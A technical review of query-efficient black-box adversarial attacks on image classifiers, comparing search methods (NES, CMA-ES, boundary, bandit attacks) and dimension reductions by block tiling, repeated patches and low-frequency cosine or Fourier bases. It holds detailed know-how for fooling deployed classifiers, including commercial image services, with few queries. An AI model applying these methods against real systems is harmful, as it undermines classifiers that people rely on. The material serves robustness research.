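# Tiling and low-frequency restrictions in black-box adversarial attacks on image classifiers

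## Black-box attacks and the cost of many dimensions

An adversarial attack on an image classifier searches for a small change to an image, called a perturbation, that makes the classifier assign a wrong label. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute how each pixel value affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and read the classifier's output, one query at a time. Tiling and low-frequency restrictions reduce the number of values the attacker has to find from about 150,000 pixel values to hundreds or thousands. With tiling, the attacker builds the perturbation from square tiles; with a low-frequency restriction, from slowly varying waves. The attacker can then no longer use any perturbation that these pieces cannot form.

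Researchers ran most of the early experiments between 2018 and 2021, using networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of well over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They usually attacked Inception v3, ResNet-50 or VGG-16. These are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position of an image.

### The classifier, the norm bound and the feedback

An image is a list x of d numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. The classifier gives x a score for each label, usually a probability, and predicts the label with the highest score. The attacker also needs a loss L, a number that measures the attack's progress. In an untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong label, the attacker commonly tries to increase the cross-entropy −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability of the correct label y. A targeted attack succeeds only with one label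 t chosen beforehand, so the attacker tries to increase log p(t). *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) instead uses the difference between the log-probability of one label and that of the most probable other label. The first label is the target t in a targeted attack and the correct label y in an untargeted one. *ZOO* uses logarithms because a well-trained network often assigns nearly all the probability to one class, which would otherwise obscure changes in the probabilities of the other classes.

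A norm bound keeps the perturbation small. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05 lets each value move by about 13 of 255 brightness levels. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. Moving every value of a 224×224 colour image by 0.05 gives a length of about 19.4, close to 20, the loosest ℓ2 bound in the experiments of *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Shukla, Sahu and colleagues, 2021). An ℓ2 bound, however, lets an attacker use the whole length on one corner of the picture.

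Targeted attacks are strictly harder than untargeted ones, since every targeted success is also an untargeted success, but not the reverse. Both usually concern a single image, whereas a universal perturbation is meant to work on most images. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) illustrates this with one pattern that, added to several different photographs, changes the label of each.

The number of queries an attack needs depends heavily on what the classifier returns. Some services return scores, others only the label. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) ran targeted attacks on Inception v3 under an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05 and varied this feedback. With all the probabilities, the median attack took 11,550 queries. With only the top label and its probability it took 49,624, and with the top label alone 2.7 million (on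 100 images rather than 1,000, and with 90% success rather than 99.2%). The label-only attack needs so many queries because the attacker has to construct a score by adding random noise to the current image many times, querying each noisy copy, and counting how often the classifier still returns the target label.

Black-box attacks are normally measured by the number of queries they make. A query budget is the number of queries the attacker may make before the attempt counts as a failure. *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the work, leaves out running time on the grounds that it reflects the attacker's hardware more than the attack. Queries can also cost money. The 2018 version cites a price of $2.40 or more per thousand predictions from Clarifai, a commercial image service, which puts a million-query attack at about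 $2,400.

Average query counts are easy to misread. The 2017 version reports a mean of 24,780 queries for targeted attacks on Inception v3, while the 2018 version reports a median of 11,550 at the same success rate. Much of the gap probably comes from a minority of images that needed very many queries. Averages also depend on which images are counted, and Shukla and colleagues count only those on which the attack succeeded. In their ResNet-50 results, under an ℓ∞ bound and a budget of 1,000 queries, a label-only attack named OPT averages 246 queries and its successor Sign-OPT averages 660. Sign-OPT's higher average doesn't show that it is the worse attack, because it succeeded on 10.3% of the images and OPT on only 5.7%.

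### Why dimension costs queries

A colour image of 224×224 pixels has 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 values. With the weights in hand, one backward pass through the network gives the slope of the loss with respect to all of them at once. That list of slopes is the gradient. Without the weights, an attacker who wants the same list has to measure it: raise value i by a small amount h and query, lower it by h and query again, and compute

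gᵢ ≈ [L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h,

where eᵢ has a one in position i and zeros everywhere else. At two queries per value, a single gradient takes 301,056 queries. For the 299×299 images that Inception v3 accepts, Chen and colleagues arrive at 536,406.

Each gradient is also only enough for one step of an attack. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) report in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that DeepFool, an efficient white-box attack, needs about 7 forward and 37 backward passes to find an untargeted perturbation for ResNet-50. If finite differences replaced each backward pass, the attack would need about 11 million queries. Chen and colleagues avoid full gradients for this reason. Their attack picks 128 values at random, estimates their slopes, updates them and then picks another 128.

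### Five search methods

Estimating the gradient accurately takes 301,056 queries, but an attack can succeed with far fewer. What an attacker can do with fewer queries depends on the information the search method is designed to get from them.

Natural evolution strategies (NES), in the form that Ilyas and colleagues use, measure slopes along random directions. The attacker draws a vector u of d Gaussian random numbers, queries x + σu and x − σu for a small σ, and multiplies the difference in loss by u. The average over n such pairs is the gradient estimate:

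ĝ = (1/2nσ) · Σ [L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ.

Each term is roughly the slope along uᵢ times uᵢ, and with enough draws the average approaches the true gradient. The attacker then moves every pixel value a fixed distance according to the sign of ĝ, clips the result to the norm bound and repeats, so using more queries per estimate leaves fewer steps within the same query budget. NES has to estimate a direction in d dimensions almost from scratch at each step. The squared cosine of the angle between ĝ and the true gradient is about n/(n + d). With fifty pairs and d = 150,528, the cosine is about 0.02, so the estimate is nearly all noise. Ilyas and colleagues give a bound that does not depend on d, but it concerns the length of the estimate, not its direction. Even so, these noisy estimates are enough for the attack to work, and their median targeted attack used in total about a fiftieth of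 the queries needed for one finite-difference gradient of the same network.

The (1+1) evolution strategy uses no gradient. It keeps one perturbation, tries one random variation of it per query, and replaces the perturbation if the variation improves the loss. The one-fifth rule, a rule of thumb from the 1960s and 1970s, lengthens the step when more than a fifth of recent trials succeed and shortens it when fewer do. The method adjusts only the perturbation and the step size, so it needs little computation even in many dimensions. It does need many queries, because a random direction in such a space is nearly at right angles to the useful one. On a simple bowl-shaped loss, the number of trials needed for a given improvement grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, d. Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019), in *Yet Another but More Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attack*, favour variations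 drawn from a Cauchy distribution over Gaussian ones. The Cauchy distribution occasionally produces very large moves, which help when the best perturbations lie at the edge of the norm bound.

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) also draws random candidates, but it adapts the distribution they come from. In each generation, as Hansen (2016) describes in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, the algorithm samples a batch of points from a Gaussian distribution with a mean, an overall step size and a covariance matrix. It ranks the points by loss, moves the mean towards the better ones and stretches the distribution along the directions in which they lay. Ideally, the covariance matrix adapts to the curvature of the loss, so that a long narrow valley becomes as easy to search as a round bowl. But a full covariance matrix has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, about 11.3 billion for a 224×224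 image. No realistic query budget is large enough to estimate that many numbers, and computing time becomes a limit even sooner, because the algorithm needs the matrix's square root. Diagonal CMA-ES sets every entry off the diagonal to zero. It learns only d step sizes, one per value, and its computation grows linearly with d, but it cannot represent that two neighbouring pixels should move together. Meunier and colleagues expect the full matrix to remain the better choice for high-precision attacks when the attacker is limited by queries rather than computing time.

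When an attacker sees only the label, there is no loss to follow. The boundary attack of Brendel and colleagues instead starts from an image that already has a wrong label and moves it towards the original. The starting image is random noise for an untargeted attack and a photograph of the target class for a targeted one. Each round first takes a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the original constant. If the label is still wrong, the attack takes a small step towards the original and checks the label again. Over many rounds the image moves along the boundary between right and wrong labels, and the perturbation shrinks. The attack adjusts the sizes of both steps, and it lengthens the sideways step when at least half of such steps keep the wrong label, a sign that the boundary is nearly flat at that scale. However, it gathers no information about which directions are good, so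 it draws every sideways step afresh from all d dimensions, and each query reveals only whether the label is still wrong. On ResNet-50 the attack made 1.2 million queries on average before it converged. Far fewer can be enough in practice, since in one targeted example the perturbed image looked like the original to a person after about 10,000.

Bayesian optimisation uses extra computation to reduce the number of queries. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to all the results so far, which gives a predicted value and an uncertainty for every untried point. A second function, such as expected improvement, weighs the two and picks the next query. The method has to model the objective across the whole search region, and the number of points needed to cover a region at a given spacing grows exponentially with its dimension. Shukla and colleagues call a direct search over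 268,203 values practically infeasible and instead search between 5×5 and 18×18 values per colour channel. Their setting is unusual for Bayesian optimisation because they use only the label and score each query −1 for failure and 0 for success, so every result is the same until the attack succeeds. Before then, the model can only steer new queries away from points close to earlier failures.

### Recent label-only attacks

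The boundary attack is now a historical baseline. In *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*, Duwe, Münz and Hoos (2026) compared newer untargeted label-only attacks, giving each 30,000 queries per image and testing 200 images per network. Their own attack, DACES, uses diagonal CMA-ES with batches of 23 candidates and saves queries by checking only some of the candidates while the batch is far from the boundary. They score each attack by summing the ℓ2 length of the perturbation over all queries, so a low total means the attack found a small perturbation early. DACES has the best average over seven ImageNet networks, but the ranking varies by network. On ResNet-50, DACES totals about 108,000 and CGBA, which exploits the geometry of the boundary, totals about 378,000. On ViT, a vision transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches, CGBA totals about 103,000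 and DACES 214,000.

Every attack in the comparison except CGBA did nearly twice as badly on ViT as on ResNet-50, so the transformer seems to be a harder target only for some search methods. If an attacker could choose the best of the five attacks for each image, the average perturbation on ImageNet would have an ℓ2 length of 1.44. Spread evenly over a 224×224 image with values from 0 to 1, that is a change of about 1/255 in each value. Query-based attacks therefore still work very well against these networks. However, the newest architecture tested dates from 2021, and the experiment doesn't show how well the attacks work against the large commercial models that accept images today.

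### Searching m values instead of d

Duwe and colleagues consider a label-only search over all the values of an ImageNet picture infeasible. DACES instead sets the values of a small grid, for example 3×16×16, and enlarges the grid to full size before each query. Chen and colleagues described a general form of this idea in 2017, in which the attacker searches over a short list z of m values and a fixed map turns z into a perturbation of d values. Their formulation allows any map, but tiling and low-frequency attacks use linear ones. The attacker chooses a matrix A with d rows and m columns before the first query, adds Az to the image x, and submits the result, clipped so that the pixel values stay valid. The classifier still receives an image of the usual size, but the attacker can use only the perturbations that some z can produce.

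The same search methods work with m in place of d. Chen and colleagues enlarge a 32×32 colour grid (m = 3,072) by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring grid values. A two-sided gradient estimate in that space takes 6,144 queries instead of 536,406, and a full covariance matrix for CMA-ES would have about 4.7 million free entries. In the small space, the attacker measures the slopes Aᵀg, where g is the gradient over all the pixels, so any part of g at right angles to every column of A doesn't affect the measurements.

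The norm bound applies to Az, not to z, so how easily the attacker can enforce it depends on A. If the columns of A are orthonormal, as with suitably scaled cosine waves, Az and z have the same ℓ2 norm. If A copies each entry of z to a block of pixels, the largest absolute value stays the same, and so does the ℓ∞ norm. Shukla and colleagues use Fourier waves with ℓ2 and copied blocks with ℓ∞, so they can enforce the bound on z before computing Az.

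## Two kinds of tiling: constant blocks and repeated patches

In the literature on black-box attacks, "tiling" can mean two constructions. In block tiling, the attacker divides the image into a grid of squares and gives every pixel in a square the same change. With a repeated tile, the attacker chooses a change for each pixel in one small patch and repeats that patch of changes across the image. On a row of nine pixels with three free values a, b and c, block tiling produces a a a b b b c c c, and a repeated tile produces a b c a b c a b c. Both are linear maps from a short list z to a full perturbation Az, but they produce very different perturbations.

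Meunier and colleagues use block tiling and call it "the tiling trick". Willmott, Sahu and colleagues (2021), in *You Only Query Once*, use the repeated tile and warn that other authors use the same name for enlarging a low-resolution perturbation.

### The gradient correlation behind block tiling

In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) introduced block tiling to get past a theoretical limit. They argue that NES is already close to the best way of estimating a gradient from a few random measurements if the attacker knows nothing about the gradient beforehand. Their proof compares NES with least squares, which picks the shortest vector consistent with all the measured slopes. The bound they compute for 100 queries on an ImageNet-sized image is uninformative, because it allows a larger gap than the two estimates could have. The conclusion still holds, because random directions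 in hundreds of thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, and with such directions the two estimates almost coincide. Any further large reduction in queries has to come from prior knowledge about the gradient.

An attack can succeed with only a rough estimate of the gradient. In a white-box test with a single step and an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05, Ilyas and colleagues used the gradient's correct sign for a random 20% of the pixel values and random signs for the rest. The network still misclassified more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet images.

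Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, and the gradient of the loss tends to be similar at neighbouring pixels too. Ilyas and colleagues computed the true gradient for 5,000 random ImageNet images and replaced its values in each k×k square of pixels with their average, separately for each colour channel. They then measured the cosine similarity between the result and the original gradient. They report that it stays relatively high even for large squares. If neighbouring gradient values were unrelated, it would be only about 1/k. Replacing each square by its average is an orthogonal projection onto the perturbations that constant blocks can form, so the squared cosine is the share of the gradient's squared length that block tiling retains.

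Local similarity differs from sparsity. A signal is sparse if a few components account for most of its length, and compressed sensing can recover such a signal from few measurements. Ilyas and colleagues found no significant sparsity in the gradients of Inception v3, whether represented by single pixel values, wavelets or principal components.

For large images and difficult attacks, *ZOO* proposes refining its interpolated grid during the search, from 32×32×3 values to 64×64×3. Constant blocks suit this schedule well because the attacker can split each block into four and give the new blocks the old block's value. The finer search can then start from exactly the perturbation that the coarser search reached.

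### The bandit attack and what the blocks saved

In bandit optimisation, a player chooses an action in each round and learns only the loss of that action. Ilyas and colleagues treat a guess at the gradient as the action. Their attack carries a running guess v, with one value per block and colour channel, from one step to the next. This makes sense because the gradient changes slowly during an attack. Along the path of an NES attack, successive gradients typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.9.

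In each round, the attack draws a short random vector u and forms two variants of the guess, v + δu and v − δu. It enlarges both to full size by copying each value into its block, moves the image slightly along each, and queries the classifier on both results. It then shifts v towards the variant that gave the higher loss, in proportion to the difference in loss. The shift is additive under an ℓ2 bound, while under an ℓ∞ bound a multiplicative rule keeps every entry of v between −1 and 1. The image moves a fixed distance along the current guess in every round. NES instead takes 100 samples for each step under the ℓ∞ bound, then starts a new estimate from scratch.

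Every step is constant within each block, so the accumulated perturbation is too, except where pixels are clipped at black or white. The blocks therefore limit the perturbation as well as the gradient estimate. Ilyas and colleagues chose blocks of 6×6 pixels after searching over settings on Inception v3. This gives a grid of about 50×50 blocks and reduces the number of values from 268,203 to roughly 7,500.

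The experiments were untargeted attacks on 10,000 images, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. The last column below covers only the images on which NES succeeded, so it is the fairest comparison of query counts.

| Attack on Inception v3 | Norm | Failures | Mean queries, own successes | Mean queries, images NES solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | ℓ∞ | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| Bandit without blocks | ℓ∞ | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
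| Bandit with blocks | ℓ∞ | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |
| NES | ℓ2 | 34.4% | 2,938 | 2,938 |
| Bandit without blocks | ℓ2 | 30.4% | 2,690 | 2,421 |
| Bandit with blocks | ℓ2 | 15.5% | 1,858 | 999 |

Adding blocks to the bandit attack cut queries on these images by 42% under the ℓ∞ bound and 59% under the ℓ2 bound, and reduced failures by at least half. Ilyas and colleagues did not combine blocks with plain NES, so the table shows only how blocks affect an attack that already reuses its earlier guesses.

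The results vary more on other networks. With settings chosen for Inception v3, the full bandit attack reduced the ℓ∞ failure rate from NES's 10.4% to 3.4% on ResNet-50, but only from 10.5% to 8.4% on VGG16. Under the ℓ2 bound, it failed more often than NES on VGG16 (17.2% against 11.6%) and used almost as many queries on the images NES had attacked successfully (1,219 against 1,244). The appendix with these results doesn't include the bandit attack without blocks, so either the blocks or the step sizes tuned on Inception v3 could explain the weaker results on VGG16.

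### Constant blocks and the norm bound

Copying a small grid's values into blocks, known as nearest-neighbour interpolation, leaves the ℓ∞ norm unchanged because the full perturbation contains the same values as the grid. The blocks can differ in size: an 18×18 grid on a 224×224 image needs some blocks 12 pixels wide and some 13. Repeating a patch also leaves the norm unchanged, because each value in the patch appears somewhere in the full perturbation.

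If each block has b×b pixels, every entry of z appears b² times in Az, so the ℓ2 norm of Az is b times that of z. For 8×8-pixel blocks, a grid with norm 1 becomes a perturbation with norm 8.

Shukla and colleagues tested constant blocks against low-frequency Fourier waves on ResNet-50, with 3×18×18 values for each and a budget of 1,000 queries. Blocks succeeded more often under an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05 (67.5% against 59.2%), and waves succeeded more often under an ℓ2 bound of 20 (66.7% against 59.5%). They suggest that each map works best under the norm it preserves. That may be part of the reason, but blocks of equal size only multiply the ℓ2 norm by their side length b, and an attacker can correct for this by dividing by b. Another possible reason is that blocks can move every pixel by the full ℓ∞ bound ε, whereas a wave reaches ε only at its crests and troughs. A single slow wave with a peak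 of ε has only about 71% of the ℓ2 norm of a block pattern that uses ±ε everywhere.

### Copying one patch across the image

Willmott and colleagues designed attacks that find a universal perturbation while querying each photograph only once or twice, because a defender can easily notice thousands of nearly identical queries. The attacker keeps the search small by optimising a patch of l×l pixels with three colour channels, which has 3l² free values.

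To test a patch, the attacker lays copies of it side by side until they cover the image. If the patch's side length l does not divide the image's width or height, the attacker cuts off the last copies at the right or lower edge. On a 224×224 image, a patch of 8×8 pixels fits 28 times in each direction, which gives 784 copies. A patch of 3×3 pixels fits 74 times, and the 75th copy in each row loses one of its three columns. The attacker adds the pattern to a batch of photographs, clips the pixel values to the valid range, queries the classifier and averages the loss over the batch.

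In the attack with one query per photograph, CMA-ES draws candidate patches and ranks them by their average loss, each measured on a fresh batch of photographs. Some of the difference in loss between two candidates therefore comes from the photographs. Averaging over a batch and using only the ranking both limit the effect of this noise. The attack with two queries per photograph estimates a gradient from paired queries along test directions, much as NES does, and averages the results over many photographs.

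Repeated patches appeared earlier in white-box work, for a different purpose. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) attacked a network that assigns a class to every pixel of a street scene. They wanted one perturbation that would hide all the pedestrians and leave the rest of the output unchanged. A perturbation with as many free values as the image can overfit, working on the images used to build it but failing on new ones. To prevent this, they made the perturbation periodic by repeating one patch, and averaged the gradient for each patch value over all the training images and all the copies.

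On the training images, the attack hid nearly 100% of the pedestrian pixels with every tile size. On new images, smaller tiles hid more of them, so overfitting was the main cause of failure. Smaller tiles also disturbed the background more. Metzen and colleagues chose a tile of 512×512 pixels, two copies of which cover a 1024×512 image side by side. With that tile, the perturbation hid 92% of the pedestrian pixels on new images and preserved 86% of the background. A tile this large would hardly help a black-box attacker, since it has 786,432 free values.

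Attackers still use repeated patches for universal perturbations. *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2024) optimises a patch whose height and width are those of the image divided by a chosen ratio, then tiles it. The ratio sets the scale of the texture. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same tiling to models that process both images and text. Both papers optimise the patch with gradients rather than queries.

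### Why a pattern can ignore position

A perturbation made for one image can exploit the object's location in that image. A universal perturbation has to work on photographs with objects in many different places, so on average it gains less from treating some parts of the image differently from others. This is only roughly true, because photographers tend to centre their subjects and the sky is usually at the top.

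A convolutional network gives a second reason. Each of its filters computes the same weighted sum at every position. On a row of pixels, the response of a filter w to a perturbation δ is

y(i) = Σⱼ wⱼ · δ(i + j).

If δ repeats every l pixels, then y does too, and every copy of the patch has the same effect on the filter. Many layers also have a stride greater than one, so they compute a response only at every second position or so. Layers with a total stride of 8 turn a 224×224 image into a 28×28 map. If those layers were linear, an 8-pixel patch would add the same amount at all 784 positions, except near the edges. In a real network, how strongly each unit responds also depends on the photograph, so the effect varies by position. But ResNet-50 averages its last feature map over all positions, and small changes in the same direction add up in that average.

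Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, analyse linear convolutional layers, assuming that the image wraps around at its edges. For a stack of such layers with stride 1, the perturbation that changes the output most is a single Fourier wave, with some mixture of the colour channels. For a layer with stride s and an image N pixels wide, it is a combination of waves whose frequencies differ by multiples of N/s. A tile that repeats every s pixels contains only one such group of waves, the one that includes the constant. The proof applies equally to every group, so it gives no reason to expect the strongest perturbation to be a repeated tile.

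Tsuzuku and Sato's experiments support the general idea. They picked one wave and added it, at an ℓ∞ size of 10/255, to ImageNet images for four convolutional networks. The wave changed 35% to 50% of the predictions. Random noise of the same size changed 8% to 12%, and the best published white-box universal perturbations changed 46% to 65%. They also tested fully connected networks, which have separate weights for every pixel, on smaller datasets. Most of these were not comparably sensitive to particular waves, which suggests that the convolutional structure causes the sensitivity.

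A repeated patch is a poor choice if the attacker's goal depends on position. Metzen and colleagues also built a universal perturbation, without tiling, that made the segmentation network output one fixed street scene for any input. The perturbation visibly resembled the target scene, with mostly horizontal and vertical edges where the buildings and fences should appear, and a small repeated patch could not have put those edges in the right places.

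### Counting the dimensions

A 28×28 grid of constant blocks divides a 224×224 image into squares of 8×8 pixels. Each square has one value per colour channel, so the search dimension is 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352. Repeating an 8×8 patch divides the image into the same squares, but all 784 share the same content, so the search dimension is 8 × 8 × 3 = 192. A 3×3 patch reduces it to 27.

| Side of the square in pixels | Search dimension, block tiling | Search dimension, repeated tile |
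|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16,875 | 27 |
| 4 | 9,408 | 48 |
| 8 | 2,352 | 192 |
| 16 | 588 | 768 |
| 32 | 147 | 3,072 |

"Tile size" is therefore ambiguous. Larger tiles shrink the search space in block tiling but expand it when a patch is repeated. In their untargeted ImageNet attacks, Willmott and colleagues used patches 3 pixels wide with CMA-ES and 8 pixels wide with gradient estimates. A full covariance matrix has 378 free entries for the 3-pixel patch and about 2.8 million for the 28×28 grid of blocks.

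The two search spaces also barely overlap. Take any block pattern with values z and any repeated tile with values w, both with 8-pixel squares and, for simplicity, one colour channel. Each block value multiplies every value of the patch exactly once, so the inner product of the two perturbations is

(Σ z) · (Σ w).

The inner product of a block pattern and a repeated tile is zero whenever either set of values sums to zero. So, apart from a uniform change in brightness or colour, every 8-pixel block pattern is orthogonal to every 8-pixel repeated tile. The gradient correlation that Ilyas and colleagues measured therefore supports only block tiling. Repeated tiles rely on the gradients agreeing at corresponding pixels of distant squares, which their experiment did not measure.

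### What each construction contains in frequency space

The following derivation comes from the definition of the discrete Fourier transform and not from any of the attack papers. It considers one row of N = 224 pixels. A frequency of k means k full cycles across the image, and the fastest possible wave alternates from pixel to pixel, with k = 112. The strength of frequency k in a perturbation δ is the absolute value of

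D(k) = Σₚ δ(p) · e^(−2πikp/N).

For blocks of width b, there are n = N/b blocks with values z₀ to zₙ₋₁, and the sum splits into two factors:

D(k) = Z(k) · B(k), with |B(k)| = |sin(πk/n) / sin(πk/N)|.

Z(k) is the Fourier transform of the short list of block values. It repeats every n cycles, so on its own it isn't concentrated at low frequencies. B(k) comes from the shape of a single block. With 8-pixel blocks, it equals 8 at k = 0, falls to zero at 28 cycles and stays small after that, with further zeros at 56, 84 and 112.

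If the block values are independent random numbers, about 91% of the energy (the squared strength summed over frequencies) in a row lies below 28 cycles per image. In two dimensions, about 82% lies below 28 cycles along both axes. The rest leaks into higher frequencies because of the sharp edges between blocks. Even blocks that alternate between +ε and −ε along the row, the fastest pattern the grid allows, have 82% of their energy at 14 cycles. Bilinear interpolation reduces the leakage by smoothing the edges.

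A repeated tile gives a different result. If a patch with values w₀ to w_(l−1) repeats every l pixels and fits exactly N/l times, the sum becomes

D(k) = W(k) · Σᵣ e^(−2πikrl/N),

where W(k) comes from the values inside the patch and r runs over the copies. At frequencies that are multiples of N/l, all the terms of the second sum equal one and add up to N/l. At every other frequency they cancel exactly. The perturbation therefore contains only the constant and multiples of 1/l cycles per pixel, whatever values the attacker puts in the patch.

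For an 8-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, these frequencies are 0, 28, 56, 84 and 112 cycles per image. The repeated patch has no energy between 0 and 28 cycles, where 8-pixel blocks have most of theirs. For a 3-pixel patch, only the constant and about 75 cycles remain, spread slightly into nearby frequencies because the last copy is cut off. A small repeated patch is therefore not a low-frequency perturbation, even though it has few free values. Averaging the perturbation over any 8×8-pixel window turns a repeated 8-pixel patch into a uniform colour, but leaves 8-pixel blocks unchanged if the windows line up with them.

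In the untargeted attack with two queries per photograph, Willmott and colleagues choose their test directions from low-frequency Fourier waves within the patch. The lowest-frequency non-constant wave in an 8-pixel patch completes one cycle in 8 pixels, so it has 28 cycles per image after the patch is copied. A wave with 7 cycles per image would need a patch at least 32 pixels wide, with at least 3,072 free values.

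## Low-frequency cosine and Fourier bases

With 8×8-pixel blocks, the sharp edges between blocks put nearly a fifth of a perturbation's energy into high frequencies. An attacker can avoid this by building the perturbation from low-frequency waves. Each free value then sets the strength of one wave across the whole image, instead of the change in one block. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) restricted black-box attacks in this way with cosine waves, and Shukla and colleagues later did the same with Fourier waves.

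### The cosine transform and its low-frequency corner

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites an image as a sum of cosine waves. Take one colour channel X of an image that is N pixels wide and N pixels high. The strength of the wave with vertical frequency k₁ and horizontal frequency k₂ is

V(k₁, k₂) = c(k₁) · c(k₂) · Σₚ Σ_q X(p, q) · cos[π(p + ½)k₁/N] · cos[π(q + ½)k₂/N].

Here p and q are the row and column of a pixel, and both run from 0 to N − 1, as do the frequencies. The constants are c(0) = √(1/N) and c(k) = √(2/N) for every other k. The N² pixel values become N² coefficients, and the inverse transform recovers the pixels exactly:

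X(p, q) = Σ Σ c(k₁) · c(k₂) · V(k₁, k₂) · cos[π(p + ½)k₁/N] · cos[π(q + ½)k₂/N],

where the sums run over k₁ and k₂. A wave with index k completes k/2 cycles across the image, and the coefficient at (0, 0) stands for a uniform change in brightness.

To draw a random low-frequency perturbation, Guo and colleagues start with an N×N array of zeros. They fill only the corner with the lowest rN×rN frequencies with random numbers, for example from a Gaussian distribution, and then apply the inverse transform. They repeat this separately for each colour channel. The frequency ratio r lies between 0 and 1, and r = 1 gives ordinary pixel noise. For a 224×224 colour image, the corner has these sizes:

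| Frequency ratio r | Side of the corner | Search dimension | Fastest wave, cycles per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 112 | 37,632 | 55.5 |
| 1/4 | 56 | 9,408 | 27.5 |
| 1/8 | 28 | 2,352 | 13.5 |
| 1/16 | 14 | 588 | 6.5 |
| 1/32 | 7 | 147 | 3 |

At r = 1/8, the attacker has as many free values as with 8-pixel blocks, and the highest cosine frequency is slightly below the 14 cycles of the fastest-alternating block pattern. Unlike a block pattern, a cosine perturbation contains no frequencies above its cut-off.

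Guo and colleagues took the idea from JPEG compression, which uses the DCT because most of a photograph's content lies in its low frequencies. They reasoned that a network trained to recognise that content should respond strongly to low frequencies.

### The Fourier version

The Fourier transform uses complex waves. Shukla and colleagues again allow nonzero coefficients D only in one rN×rN corner of the array, and compute the perturbation as

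δ(p, q) = (1/N) · Σ Σ D(k₁, k₂) · e^(2πi(k₁p + k₂q)/N).

The result is generally not a real image. For real pixel values, the coefficient at (N − k₁, N − k₂) has to be the complex conjugate of the one at (k₁, k₂). Those partners lie in the opposite corner of the array, which the restriction has set to zero. An attacker can fill in the partners or simply keep the real part of the result, and the two methods give the same image up to a factor of two. With the real part, a coefficient a + ib contributes

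(1/N) · (a · cos θ − b · sin θ), with θ = 2π(k₁p + k₂q)/N.

Each entry of the corner supplies two free values, one for a cosine wave and one for a sine wave, which together set the strength of the combined wave and the position of its crests. A DCT coefficient sets only the strength of a wave whose crests are in fixed positions.

The corner also limits the direction of the waves. A crest runs along the line where k₁p + k₂q stays constant. With both frequencies positive, moving right along a crest means moving up, so every slanted wave in the corner has crests that rise to the right. Crests that fall to the right need frequencies of opposite sign, which the Fourier array stores in a different corner. Each DCT wave contains both slants in equal strength, because

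cos a · cos b = ½ · [cos(a + b) + cos(a − b)].

A single DCT coefficient thus produces something like a soft checkerboard, so an attacker who wants stripes in one slanted direction has to approximate them by combining several coefficients. Shukla and colleagues did not test how much the missing slant weakens the attack. An attacker could recover it by using a second corner, but this would nearly double the search dimension.

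The same r also sets a different frequency limit in the two arrays, because index k stands for k/2 cycles per image in the DCT and k cycles in the Fourier transform. A corner 12 entries wide reaches 5.5 cycles per image with cosines and 11 with Fourier waves.

Shukla and colleagues tested whether their attack needs both sines and cosines. On ResNet-50, with an ℓ2 bound of 20 and 1,000 queries, it succeeded on 64.4% of images with cosines alone, 63.7% with sines alone and 66.7% with both. They kept the search dimension roughly equal, with 18×18 entries per channel for one kind of wave and 12×12 for both. The combined search therefore also used lower-frequency waves, so the small gain could come from the lower frequencies or from the freedom to shift the waves' crests.

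### Norms under the two transforms

The DCT with these constants is orthonormal, so it preserves the ℓ2 norm. The complex Fourier transform also preserves it, but taking the real part does not, because it halves the energy of every wave except the constant one. Without a correction, a coefficient vector of length 20 gives a perturbation of length only about 14. Multiplying the non-constant waves by √2 restores the full length.

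Neither transform preserves the ℓ∞ norm. If the attacker fills an 18×18 DCT corner with random values of +0.05 or −0.05, the typical pixel changes by only about 0.004, less than a tenth of an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05. But if all the values are +0.05, the waves add up at the top-left pixel and change it by about 0.14, nearly three times the bound. The attacker therefore has to enforce the bound on the pixels after the transform. Scaling the whole perturbation down leaves pixels away from the peak far below the bound, and clipping the peaks adds higher frequencies.

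This fits the comparison of maps by Shukla and colleagues, in which Fourier waves did better under an ℓ2 bound and constant blocks did better under an ℓ∞ bound. The blocks needed slightly fewer queries per success in both cases, 46 versus 56 under ℓ∞ and 51 versus 55 under ℓ2. The comparison may be a little uneven, because the Fourier search probably had 864 free values and the block search 972. The paper gives 18×18 values per channel for both maps, but the ℓ2 result for Fourier waves is the same, including the query count, as the result for sines and cosines on a 12×12 corner.

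### Changing only the sampling step

Many black-box attacks repeatedly draw random noise, so an attacker can often restrict them to low frequencies by replacing only the noise. Guo and colleagues tried this on the boundary attack and NES, both against ResNet-50.

In the boundary attack, the random sideways step uses low-frequency noise instead of pixel noise. The restriction applies only to these steps, not to the starting image. If the attack starts from ordinary noise, its high-frequency components keep their pattern, and the attack can remove them only by gradually reducing their amplitude.

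In an untargeted test on 1,000 images, Guo and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the perturbation's ℓ2 length fell below 12.27. The median successful attack took 1,128 queries with low-frequency noise and 4,020 with pixel noise. The low-frequency attack needed 2,926 queries to reach an average perturbation length of 6.98, while the pixel-noise attack needed 14,217.

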